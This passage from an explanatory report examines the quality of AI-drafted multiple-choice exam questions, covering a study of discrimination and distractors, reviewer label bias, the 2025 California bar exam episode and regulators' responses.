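The edited drafts were not too easy, and more of them fell in the acceptable range of difficulty than the educators' questions did. But they distinguished poorly between strong and weak trainees. Reliability measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people. The researchers estimated that an exam would need 116 questions like the edited drafts to reach a reliability of 0.70, compared with 48 like the educators'.

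Each comparison of individual questions is uncertain because there were only 30 questions on each side. The gap in discrimination had a p-value of 0.04, above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set because they ran two tests. Still, almost every measure of how well the questions separated trainees showed a gap in the same direction, as did most earlier comparisons of generated and human questions.

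Much of the trouble seems to come from the answer options. Of the six drafts with negative discrimination, five had at least three distractors that almost nobody chose, and four had a distractor that stronger trainees favoured. The trainees noticed nothing wrong and rated both sets about equally clear and relevant.

The researchers conclude that the questions were not ready for an exam, even though their difficulty was plausible. They suggest that editors naturally concentrate on the key and the wording, and they recommend deliberate work on each distractor. That advice is sensible but untested. Their workflow already included checking the distractors for real misconceptions, so another checklist item may not be enough. They also did not test the unedited drafts, so nobody knows how many faults the editors removed.

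### Does the AI label bias the reviewer?

Reviewers may also judge a question by who they think wrote it. In the Bonn test by Laupichler and colleagues, students marked down the wording of questions labelled as ChatGPT's, even though half of the labels were false.

The label also lowered the ratings for relevance to the students' exam, and it lowered them more for the faculty member's questions than for ChatGPT's. The penalty was only a fraction of a point, since the average ratings were all between 5.4 and 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who knew more about AI, or liked it more, were no less biased.

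Even this small effect is uncertain. Each question seems to have had the same label for every student, and the analysis allowed for differences between students but not between questions, so part of the gap could come from the questions themselves rather than their labels. The raters were also students, so the test doesn't show whether a teacher would reject a sound question because a chatbot wrote it.

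The opposite error, trusting a machine's output too readily, is called automation bias. Morilova and other members of a measurement council's AI group list it among the significant challenges for testing in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024). It is more likely when the wording is fluent, as it usually is in generated questions.

Researchers are right to hide a question's source from reviewers, because they want a fair comparison. In ordinary teaching, hiding it has a drawback, because a reviewer who knows that a model wrote the question can look for the faults models tend to make, such as a second correct answer. Hiding the source also does not guarantee a good review, as the California bar examination showed.

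### The California bar examination

In April 2025 the State Bar of California (2025) disclosed that ACS Ventures, the company that advises it on exam statistics, had developed some of the multiple-choice questions on the February bar exam with drafting help from AI. According to the statement, panels and a subject matter expert had reviewed the questions before the exam.

The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* (2025) reports that ACS used ChatGPT to draft 29 of the 200 questions and gave them a standard structure, but did not check them for accuracy, bias or suitability to new lawyers. Panels of recently licensed lawyers, lawyers who supervise them, and law school faculty were responsible for those checks, followed by the one expert.

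The review was less thorough than this suggests, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026). One expert covered all seven subjects, whereas the national body that writes most states' questions uses two per subject. Because the State Bar was short of time, he did not review 23 questions it had tried out in November. Twelve days before the exam, he read all 200 questions and found six that might be wrong in law, but the State Bar had already printed the papers. He had approved four of those six at his first review, which is a good reason to review questions again after editing.

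After the exam, ACS flagged statistical problems in 13 of the 29 AI-drafted questions (45 percent), compared with 27 of the other 171 (16 percent). A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The State Bar removed six of the AI-drafted questions from scoring, all for negative discrimination. On one criminal law question, 34 percent of candidates chose the keyed answer and 50 percent chose the same wrong option, as one would expect if that option were also defensible.

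The State Bar's own comparison is much more favorable to the AI-drafted questions, but it covers only questions that counted towards scores, which leaves out the worst ones. It gives an average discrimination of 0.18 for the AI-drafted questions, 0.21 for those from the test-preparation company Kaplan, and 0.19 for those taken from a first-year law exam. Across all 29 AI-drafted questions, the average is about 0.13, based on figures in the State Bar's petition.

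The questions differed in more than the drafting tool. The AI-drafted questions filled late gaps in the exam, many of them in criminal law and procedure, while Kaplan's lawyers wrote and revised their questions over several rounds. Less legal editing may explain part of the difference between the two sets. The auditor criticised the lack of planning, disclosure and oversight, but did not consider the use of AI a problem in itself.

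The State Bar eventually removed 29 questions, from all sources. The panels had found issues in 17, without knowing who had written each one. The expert had approved all 25 that he saw at his first review, after making revisions. These counts cover only removed questions, so they do not show how many others the reviewers kept from failing.

ACS drafted these questions and also helped to judge them, by running the panels and analysing the results. In May 2025 the state's Supreme Court accepted the scoring but remained concerned about the undisclosed use of AI, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). The court ordered a return to the national questions for the July exam.

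### Classroom quizzes and high-stakes exams

The Singapore researchers set a stricter standard for exams than for practice, because a bad question in a licensing exam can help to decide whether someone may work as a lawyer. A bad practice question wastes a few minutes, and the teacher can withdraw it immediately. For practice, the researchers accept edited drafts if an educator has checked the facts and added clear explanations, and if nobody treats the results as proof of competence. For exams, they also want evidence from students' answers that a question separates stronger students from weaker ones, that its distractors work and that it adds to the test's reliability. A practice question that meets this standard can later be used in an exam.

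One class can't supply that evidence, because with 30 students, one student's answer can change the discrimination index by more than 0.1. A teacher can still check which students chose each option. An option that nobody picks probably needs replacing, and an option marked wrong that attracts the best students may be a second correct answer.

In a 2024 survey cited by Education Week (2026), about 36 percent of teachers and school and district leaders expected AI to make standardized testing worse within five years, and 19 percent thought it might improve it. *You Can Use AI to Create Assessments in a Snap. You Shouldn’t* (Cipriano, Huggins-Manley and Lu, 2026), an opinion piece in the same publication, gives five reasons for caution about using AI to write tests, score them and interpret the results. The bar exam supports the warning about writing tests, at least when time is short and the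 stakes are high. The evidence from practice quizzes supports it less strongly.

Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, wants to "avoid the inappropriate use of untested technologies" in the highest-stakes assessment. It has asked exam boards what safeguards they have, plans further guidance and may change its rules. Its position covers assessment in general, not just question writing.

Since November 2025, State Bar staff have needed approval from its Board of Trustees to use AI in drafting bar exam questions. The committee in charge of the exam has also approved a plan to recruit 21 subject experts, three for each subject, in place of the one who reviewed the February exam.
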